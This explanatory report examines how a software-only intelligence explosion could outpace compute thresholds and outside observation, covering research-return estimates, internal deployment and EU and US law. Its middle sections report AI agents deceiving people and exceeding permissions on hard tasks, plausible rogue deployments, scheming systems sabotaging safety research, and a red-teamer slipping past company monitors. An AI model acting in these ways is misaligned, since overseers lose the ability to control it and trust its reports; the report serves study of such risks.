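# Why a software-only intelligence explosion could outpace compute governance and outside observation

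## What is a software-only intelligence explosion?

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI software so fast that years of progress happen within months or less, without any additional chips. The general idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The software-only version is narrower because all the improvement comes from software running on existing chips.

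People also call this "recursive self-improvement", but they use the phrase loosely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and their risks, found that some writers apply it to any case in which AI helps improve AI, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for research that runs without humans. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so the weak sense already applies there. This report is about the strong sense, in which each improvement helps produce the next and progress keeps speeding up.

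### Chips, training and software

Compute is processing power, which AI developers get from specialised chips in data centres. They use much of it for training, which turns data into a working model by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers. For the largest models, the main training run takes months. Post-training follows and is usually much shorter. It might turn a model that can only imitate internet text into one that answers questions, or improve a particular skill such as programming. Developers also use compute for inference, which means running the finished model for customers or their own staff, and for experiments, in which researchers test ideas before using them in a large training run.

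Software is everything else: the design of the model, the training method, the data, the code, and the tools that let a trained model do things like browse the web or split a job among copies of itself. Better software can give a model an ability that no earlier model had, or provide an existing ability with less compute. Researchers track the second kind of gain as algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute.

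The efficiency gains have been large. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected the measurements in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. The training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen months. Developers can use such gains to run more copies of the same model on the same chips, or use the saved compute to train a more capable model.

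### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI systems devise better algorithms, training data and post-training methods, which produce better AI systems. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Post-training takes much less time. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Chip factories then have to adopt the new technology and produce a stock of new chips, which takes many months. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the chip factories, and a new factory takes years to build.

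These delays affect how visible each loop is, as well as how fast it runs. A better chip design doesn't improve AI until the chips have been made and delivered, so both hardware loops involve orders, shipments and construction sites. Developers can use a better training method immediately on chips they have already installed, so only the software loop can continue without new hardware.

A software-only explosion will probably also start first. AI research is digital work, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them. Much chip expertise, by contrast, passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and building factories calls for advanced robotics, where progress has been slow. If the software loop is too weak to produce an explosion on its own, Forethought still thinks the hardware loops could produce one later. That explosion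 would be less sudden and much harder to hide.

### A toy model

Whether the software loop speeds up or dies away depends on whether the AI research workforce grows faster than the work needed for each new improvement. Forethought's toy model illustrates this with one AI system that can do every part of AI research and writes one paper a month. Its papers only reduce the compute it needs to run, without making it any smarter. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many systems, which doubles the workforce. But the easy ideas are found first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the last.

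Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the next takes 6 and the one after that takes 18. One system writes the first 2 papers in 2 months. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of systems, so two systems write the next 6 papers in 3 months, and four write the next 18 in 4.5 months. Progress slows down even though the workforce is growing. If each doubling instead needed only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the three doublings would take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress would speed up.

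| Efficiency doubling | Systems at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (×1.5) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether they get harder faster than the workforce grows. If the number of papers required exactly doubled each round (2, then 4, then 8), every round would take two months and efficiency would grow at a steady exponential rate.

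In the accelerating case, the rounds shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into eight months in the model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop matching reality at some earlier point, perhaps after a very large amount of progress. Software can also improve quickly in the fading case. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling took a month and each later one took 35% longer, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

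### Why r must exceed 1

The same race can go into an equation. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the research effort that goes into improving it. Chan and colleagues use a standard form from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves. The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software gets better. The number λ measures how much the speed rises with additional effort, and λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work.

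The first case is a period in which people do the research and effort and software both grow at steady rates. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of software, A^(−β) × E^λ. For this rate to stay constant, β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of E. So software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. Because r is the growth rate of software divided by that of effort, researchers can estimate it from past data, before AI systems have taken over the research.

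Now let AI do all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. If software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour, then E is simply a constant times A. Substituting that into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

and so the growth rate of software is c × A^(λ−β). It rises as A rises only if λ is larger than β, which is to say only if r is above 1. At exactly 1 the growth rate stays constant, and below 1 it falls. (In the toy model, tripling the number of papers corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and the milder increase to about 1.7.)

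The argument depends most on the assumption that doubling the quality of the software doubles the labour. This follows almost directly if A measures inference efficiency, because a system that needs half as much compute to run can run in twice as many copies. The assumption is much shakier if the software has made each system more capable, and Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable in that case. Ord goes further and says that equations of this kind describe a labour explosion, with ever more researchers of the same ability, and do not model rising intelligence. The equations therefore probably give something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

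### Where the researchers would come from

A company could double its staff of AI researchers every few months, which no company can do with human researchers. This is possible because training a large model takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it once training ended.

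Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the possible AI workforce. Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5×10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researcher-equivalents. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ.

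This calculation relies on an explicit assumption by Chan and colleagues that AI systems with expert-level research skills will cost about as much to run as today's systems. They might cost more. The benchmark figure measures how much text a model produces in a working day, not how much expert research it completes. Forethought considers the possibility that the first fully capable systems will have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million systems would then do the work of a few thousand people, roughly the number a leading company already has, and the large increase in research labor would have to wait until efficiency gains made the systems less expensive to run.

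Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and computing, published an earlier version of the calculation in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). It combined two conversion rates, one based on the speed of human thought and the other on how many tokens a model needs for software tasks of known length. It estimated 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Even the low end is forty times the roughly 10,000 people who then worked at frontier AI companies. But Epoch AI counted workers only for tasks that AI could already do, so the estimate supports the claim about quantity but doesn't settle the question of quality.

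Most of the inference capacity in such estimates serves paying customers, and using it for research would mean serving fewer of them. That would be expensive, but a company can decide to do it without buying more chips.

### Is r above 1?

The most direct estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency in three branches of AI. Their central estimates of r, as reported by Chan and colleagues, range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. The 90% intervals are wide. Those for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward (0.38 to 2.71), extend below 1, while the interval for language models (1.07 to 3.21) lies entirely above it.

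Even the intervals are open to doubt. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers, which is a rough proxy at best. The data also come from years when compute was growing fast, so the estimates may credit researchers with progress that came from the added compute. Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason. Most estimates also leave out post-training and the tools around a model, and including these would push the estimates up.

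Existing estimates also mostly use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run depends on inference efficiency. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relies mainly on inference data and estimates returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI already does all the research. This adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks AI can perform must grow fast enough to keep the tasks left to humans from limiting progress. Growth in that share isn't enough by itself, because it spreads the same compute over more tasks without adding any researchers. On recent trends this capability condition looks easier to meet (returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22), so the doubt is mainly about efficiency.

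Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. Forethought estimated about a 50% chance that the software loop accelerates. The two analyses rely partly on the same few measurements of efficiency, so they are not fully independent. Whether the loop would accelerate is unsettled, and even with r above 1, limits on experiments and the length of training runs could hold it back.

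The present speed of AI research doesn't settle whether r is above 1 either. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. A one-off gain of that size could occur with r above or below 1.

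METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to learn even this much, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Most proposals for governing AI instead track chips or require safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Forethought warns that rapid software progress would quickly make such measures outdated for the leading developers. Public releases are a poor substitute, because companies use their research systems internally first. An inspector counting chips and a customer waiting for the next model might both notice nothing unusual for a few months while the loop was already running. Outsiders would need some other evidence that shows the change in time to act.

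## Why might a developer keep its strongest AI systems inside the company?

A developer has each new AI system before its customers do. After training, staff still have to test the system, add safeguards and fit it into products. They also learn much about its strengths and faults by using it for their own work. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published an early study of this stage, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. This stage may last a few weeks before a public release, or it may continue indefinitely.

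The system staff use can also differ from the one customers get. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests, but also keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with everything. An internal system might have access to the company's code, its chips and the training of its own successors. Stix and colleagues admit that much of this is speculation, because companies have published little about how they use their own systems.

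Some of the difference remains after release. In June 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with filters that detect requests for work on building frontier language models and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company didn't want to speed up other developers whose safeguards might be worse than its own. The filters don't affect most AI research, but they do cover tasks such as building the training pipeline for a large new model, the kind of work that drives the software loop. Anthropic's own staff use Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that they use it "heavily" for coding and generating data.

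### The incentive to automate researchers

Stix and colleagues first argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has, so a system that could do their job might be worth more to the company as a researcher than as a product. A company that went from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions could come to see its sales revenue as small compared with the value of that labour.

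The company with the best AI system can automate the most research, so its lead compounds. Selling the system would let competitors use it for their own research. If the first company to build AI that matches people in every area can expect to take most of the market, it has a reason to withhold the system and to say less about what the system can do.

Stix and colleagues imagine a company where AI researchers raise the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency from an assumed threefold to ninefold, which would fit a year of progress into six months. This would double the rate of progress, although they describe it as tripling. Tripling the rate would improve efficiency 27-fold in a year and fit a year of progress into four months.

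They name two dangers. One is loss of control, mainly through "scheming", where an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming system that did AI research could influence the training of its successors or quietly weaken the safety research meant to catch it. Fast progress makes this worse, because the company has a reason to switch to each better system as soon as it exists, which leaves less time to check any of them.

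The other danger is that a few people gain great power without anyone outside noticing. This could happen even if the AI system isn't misaligned and does exactly what its users ask. A company's leaders, or a smaller group with privileged access, might acquire abilities in cyber operations, persuasion and intelligence analysis that only states have had until now. Voters and courts could do little to restrain people whose abilities they didn't know about. The most extreme case Stix and colleagues consider is a coup, which would need far fewer human conspirators if AI systems did most of the work.

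This argument about incentives doesn't establish when research would become worth more to a company than sales. The leading developers still sell very strong models. The start-up Safe Superintelligence is an exception. It has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will keep every earlier system inside the company.

### Why a company might want secrecy, and how it could pay for it

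A company that keeps a system to itself can still tell the public about it, so it would need another reason to hide the system's existence or how much it has sped up research. The most defensible reason is probably to prevent theft. A rival state that stole a system capable of automating AI research could close most of its gap with the developer at once, and thieves are less likely to target a system they haven't heard of.

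A developer might also want to avoid intervention by its own government. Officials who learned that an intelligence explosion had begun might order the company to slow down, particularly if the public was panicking about jobs or catastrophe, or they might nationalise it. They could also decide that the work was a military asset and impose secrecy themselves. Another reason to keep a breakthrough quiet is that competitors who learned of it might spend more and take greater risks to catch up.

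The company would still have to pay for chips, electricity and staff, most obviously by continuing to sell weaker models, which cost less to run and need less protection. Some evidence suggests this could work. Lü Qian's *Domestic Models in Hot Pursuit* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites data from the payments company Ramp in which Fable 5 made up only 11.4% of companies' spending on models. Business customers were choosing models by price and performance for each kind of work, and much of that work didn't need the strongest model on sale.

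But a company can't let its public models fall too far behind. In August 2026, on the same day that Anthropic disclosed a stronger unreleased model, the Chinese developer Zhipu released an open model that Lü describes as close to Fable 5 in programming. Customers with such an alternative might stop paying for models that their supplier no longer improved. The company could instead raise money from private investors or a government, or sell limited access to a few firms that would pay a great deal, such as quantitative traders.

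Several factors make secrecy less attractive or harder to maintain. Training may depend on data from large numbers of customers using an up-to-date model, and investors like growth they can see. Foreign intelligence services would probably find out anyway, which weakens a government's reason to demand secrecy. A large workforce might leak information, and the biggest data centres are visible from space.

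A software-only intelligence explosion needs no new data centres, and from outside, a data centre running AI researchers looks much like one serving customers. This weakens the objection that data centres would give the secret away. A leak from the workforce is also less likely if AI systems do most of the work and only a small team knows the whole picture, though someone on that team might still speak out. Money is a weaker objection if the secret only has to last months, as it might in a software explosion. A fully secret intelligence explosion still seems somewhat unlikely, but it is plausible enough to worry about.

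### How long outsiders have waited

Companies rarely publish when staff began using a system, so there are few measured cases. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and that it finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, more than a year before making it public. Unusually, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview states that staff could use the first early version from 24 February 2026.

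| System | Earliest known internal use | Later event | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Late 2022 | Made public, early 2024 | Over a year |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Leak reveals the model, 26 March 2026 | 30 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Release to selected partners, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
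| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | General release of Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | By 15 July 2026 | Disclosure, 14 August 2026; no release planned | At least 30 days |

The row for Fable 5 shows when the public got a model of that class, since Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, dates the general release of Fable 5 to 9 June, and Anthropic still blocked the riskiest uses.

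These few cases don't establish a trend towards longer delays. The Mythos delay was shorter than the one for GPT-4, even counting to the release of Fable 5. But if research sped up, outsiders could fall further behind even if delays stayed the same. At twice the old pace, a 105-day delay would cover progress that used to take about seven months.

It also matters whether staff use the systems they have. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Outsiders learned from this that a stronger system existed, but not whether anyone at OpenAI was using it to build the next one.

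### Concealment, confidentiality and misread disclosures

Deliberate concealment means hiding a system or its abilities from people who would otherwise act on the information. None of the cases in the table is clear evidence of it. Companies also keep quiet about unreleased products for ordinary commercial reasons, and the first month of Mythos Preview looks like an example. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had already drafted an announcement, which a "human error" left in a publicly searchable data store. After that report, according to Quartz, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and called it "a step change" in performance.

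That month would have looked the same to an outsider if Anthropic had intended to hide the model for good. The regular risk report it published that February discussed no model stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model, although staff began using Mythos Preview the same month.

Outsiders can also misunderstand information that a company publishes, as happened with Model 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released on 14 August, disclosed that staff were heavily using Model 2, which is stronger than Mythos 5. The 186-page report covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them.

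Other accounts soon differed. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), attributed the decision to withhold the model to fears about misalignment and cybersecurity. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes the raised rating as covering smaller hazards. The Next Web reported that it covered catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings, which matches the heading in Anthropic's report. A policymaker who relied on the brief summaries could have misunderstood why Anthropic withheld the model or which risk had risen.

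The capability figures were also easy to misread, because Anthropic's general capability index suggested little change while a test closer to AI research showed a clear jump. Lü reports that Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the general index, with a wide margin of error. On the other test, made from 449 real problems in Anthropic's research and development, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

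Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Anthropic may have held Model 2 back because the model was highly specialised for internal work, or because the company feared that a release would cause harm or speed up other developers. The scores are consistent with specialisation but don't rule out the other reasons. Whatever the motive, Anthropic had a better research tool than its customers had, and they learned of it at least a month late.

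### Why testing before release comes too late

Many safety policies call for tests before a model's public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, written in January 2025, argues that this approach is borrowed from products such as cars and toys, where most of the danger is to the customer. A powerful AI system can endanger people who have never used it, even before its release. Thieves can steal it as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) can pursue unintended goals during internal use or even during training.

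Theft is the hardest of these risks to undo. A company can withdraw a public model or tell its staff to stop using an internal one, which ends the danger from that use. But someone could still steal the trained model, even if nobody is using it. METR acknowledges that secrecy gives some protection against theft, so it doesn't ask companies to publish everything. It wants them to forecast dangerous abilities before training, test for them before widespread internal use, monitor their own systems and disclose how they manage the risks.

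Anthropic did something like the recommended early test with Mythos Preview. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. A day is very short for judging a new model, and the review came after training, so it couldn't address theft or anything that went wrong while the model was still learning. But it took place six weeks before Anthropic's partners got the model, earlier than any test tied to public release.

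Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models, and to confidential information about how they used them, for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

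When progress was easy to check, the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

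The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI system and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, and the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR therefore judged that current models would find it very difficult to do the same, because they have to reason in readable text on hard tasks.

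This is the best outside evidence so far on AI agents inside these companies, and it is moderately reassuring about early 2026. METR expected it to become outdated quickly, as more robust rogue deployments became substantially more plausible within months. METR therefore favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals over assessing one model when it is released publicly. Such assessments would cover systems like Model 2 that never go on sale, if the company gives the assessors access.

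## What would compute thresholds miss?

METR favours regular assessments of whole companies, which would need a rule for choosing the companies. The main laws on advanced AI already use a compute threshold, which places legal duties on a developer once it trains a model using more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

A compute threshold could miss a software-only explosion in two ways. A model might become dangerous while its training compute stayed below the threshold, or a developer already above the threshold might start improving its models much faster without crossing another one.

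### Why regulators count training operations

Regulators chose compute partly because it is physical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and so hard to control. Large-scale training, by contrast, takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, and a few companies dominate the supply of those chips. Cloud companies could also report how much compute their customers use, so a regulator wouldn't have to rely only on the developer's own reports.

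The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate a model's training compute. For many large language models, a developer can multiply the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Or it can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 23 days to do this, and nearly eight months to reach 10²⁶.

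Developers also know the total training compute in advance, because they have to reserve chips before the main training run begins. A developer that expects to pass the EU's threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training hasn't finished. A rule based on capability tests would start later, because it requires a model to test.

Language models have improved predictably as developers trained them with more compute, so a compute threshold can pick out the models most likely to be dangerous and leave small developers alone. *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act describes training compute only as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability at the time the law took effect, and the European Commission's guidelines call it an "imperfect proxy".

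### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold was unchanged as of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Anyone who trains a model with that much compute, or starts a training run intended to use that much, is a "frontier developer". A "large" frontier developer, which has heavier duties, is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue tests and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

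| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue | No test | Above $500 million a year, for the heavier duties only |
| Later training by the same developer | Counts towards the total | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count |
| Synthetic training data | The compute used to generate it counts, unless the data is public | The definitions don't mention it |
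| Fine-tuning by another company | That company takes on a provider's duties only above one-third of the original compute | The definitions set no separate limit |

A developer therefore can't stay below any of these thresholds by keeping the first training run small and then fine-tuning heavily. The EU's count is the broadest. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. The Commission also treats everything the developer later does to a model as part of the same model, so the total can pass the threshold years after the main run. The one-third rule for other companies, which the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, is much looser and exempts most fine-tuning.

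The EU definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. It is uncertain how this exclusion applies to a model that staff use heavily but customers never get.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

Better software reduces the compute a developer needs for any given capability, but the legal threshold stays where it is. Chan and colleagues use a recent estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The compute needed for a fixed capability then halves every 4.5 months, and the time it takes to fall tenfold is

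4.5 months × log₂(10) ≈ 15 months

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ operations today. In 15 months, a developer could reach it with 10²⁶ and no longer exceed California's threshold. After another 15 months, it would take 10²⁵, the EU's threshold. If software improved ten times as fast, each tenfold drop would take about 45 days.

| Halving time of the compute needed | Time to fall tenfold | Time to fall a hundredfold |
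|---|---|---|
| 14 months (slow end of the 2012–2023 estimate) | 47 months | 93 months |
| 8 months (central 2012–2023 estimate) | 27 months | 53 months |
| 4.5 months (recent estimate) | 15 months | 30 months |
| 0.45 months (ten times the recent pace) | 1.5 months | 3 months |

Software progress would take time to reach ten times its present pace, and much of the erosion of compute thresholds would happen before then. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates of Ho and Whitfill and find that, after full automation, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, by which point progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. If those doublings are all gains in training efficiency, they would reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability 512-fold. The first tenfold reduction would take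 around eleven months, and the last would take less than three. This assumes that the returns to research effort stay at their estimated level and that no other bottleneck appears, so it is closer to a fast case than a forecast.

The calculation may also exaggerate how far small training runs can catch up, because some improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains over older designs in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. A technique that makes a leading developer ten times more efficient might do much less for someone training below the threshold. The 4.5-month figure is also an average for general capability, and the compute needed for a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, could fall faster or slower.

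Some models could be dangerous below the threshold even without gains in efficiency. Sastry and colleagues write that one limit of governing AI through compute is that narrow models can have dangerous abilities but need little compute. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation might then be needed.

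In a software-only explosion, the first dangerous small model would probably come from a leading developer rather than a start-up or a university, because only that developer would have the new methods. The company would already have duties under SB 53 for its larger models, but a small model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations wouldn't count as a frontier model, however capable it was. California encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models but doesn't require it.

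Lowering the threshold would fix the problem only temporarily. A tenfold cut would last about 15 months at the recent pace of progress, or about six weeks at ten times that pace, and lawmaking takes much longer than six weeks. California's Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The Commission can amend the EU's figure itself through a delegated act, but it has faced political pressure to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to any change, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, although tens of models were about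 to pass the existing threshold. A lower one would cover many more models, most of them nowhere near the frontier.

The EU has a better remedy because it can designate models individually. The Commission can give a model below 10²⁵ FLOP the same legal status as a model above it if their capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can consider how autonomously the model works and which tools it has. Designation responds to the danger directly, so efficiency gains don't weaken it, but the Commission has to know that the model exists. The definitions in California and New York don't allow individual designation.

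The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission reads this as a level that changes over time. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can already argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. If the frontier moved quickly, a developer could have grounds for that argument within months of training a model, even though the model was as dangerous as before.

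### Gains that training compute doesn't capture

The erosion calculation covers only more efficient training. Developers can also get better results by improving a model after its main training run or changing how they use it, and a count of training operations reflects these gains poorly or not at all.

Post-training does go into the legal total, but its effect can be far out of proportion to the compute it uses. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that selected post-training techniques improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more compute would. Take a model trained with 2×10²⁵ operations. After a tenfold gain of this kind it would perform like a model trained with 2×10²⁶, twice California's threshold, while the legal total might hardly have moved. (A developer that spent heavily on reinforcement learning would add more to the total, so the size of the gap depends on the technique.)

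A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or have many copies attempt a problem and keep the best answer, without adding to the total that compute thresholds measure. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level and the task. Some of that fall comes from better hardware, but much of it comes from software, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips could get much more reasoning out of the same model each year. The EU would count these inference operations only if the developer used the answers as private training data for a model.

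In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The Commission lets developers leave the larger model's training compute out of the small model's count. But it also lists distillation among the techniques for developing a single model, and it treats a company's later work on a model as part of that model's life. It is therefore unclear whether a company that distils its own model starts a new count. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original act covered distilled models, but the final version leaves them out of its definition.

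Gains from better agent tools are the hardest to express as a number of operations. An agent might improve because its developer gave it a better way to search a large body of code, test its own work or divide a project among copies of itself. The underlying model would be the same, so its training compute would be too. The EU could consider the new tools when deciding whether to designate a model, but officials would have to know what the tools are and make a judgement.

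### Faster progress above the threshold

The leading developers are already above the compute threshold, and MultiState judges that both state laws cover the most advanced developers. For these companies, the threshold gives the same result whether their software improves threefold in a year or in a month.

The EU requires developers to report a model's estimated compute to two significant figures, not just whether it crosses the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 3.0×10²⁶ operations and, six months later, trains another with the same compute but methods that are ten times as efficient. The second model might match one that would have taken 3.0×10²⁷ operations with the old methods, but the company would report the same compute for both.

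If the company instead improved its existing model through post-training, it might not have to notify the Commission again, because the Commission would regard the improved version as the same model, with the same legal status. The company would still have to keep assessing the model's risks, but the threshold would not alert the Commission to the improvement.

The research behind such an improvement would be even less visible in the total. The Commission lets developers leave out compute used for exploratory research that leads to more efficient training, because that compute improves a model only "through lessons learnt by humans". This exemption is reasonable when people do the research. But in a software-only explosion, AI systems would design the experiments and learn the lessons, and it is unclear from the guidelines whether the exemption would still apply. Counting the experiments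 would help only a little, because the total would show how much compute the company had used for research but not how much its software had improved.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that they proposed them only as a first filter. The EU's law supports this. Its threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest, and the law also provides for benchmarks and individual designation. Sastry and colleagues describe compute as one part of AI governance and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. The reply is a good answer to the complaint that a high compute count doesn't prove a model is dangerous. Thresholds are also still useful for identifying the few companies where a software-only explosion could plausibly begin.

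But a threshold used as a filter still misses dangerous models below it, and it still doesn't show how fast the companies above it are improving. Regulators have to learn that from other sources, such as the reports those companies must file or checks on how they use their chips.

### Attaching duties to companies

A law could instead cover a whole company and everything it builds. A leading developer would then have the same duties for a small distilled model below the compute threshold as for its largest one. The law still wouldn't cover a dangerous model from a company too small to qualify.

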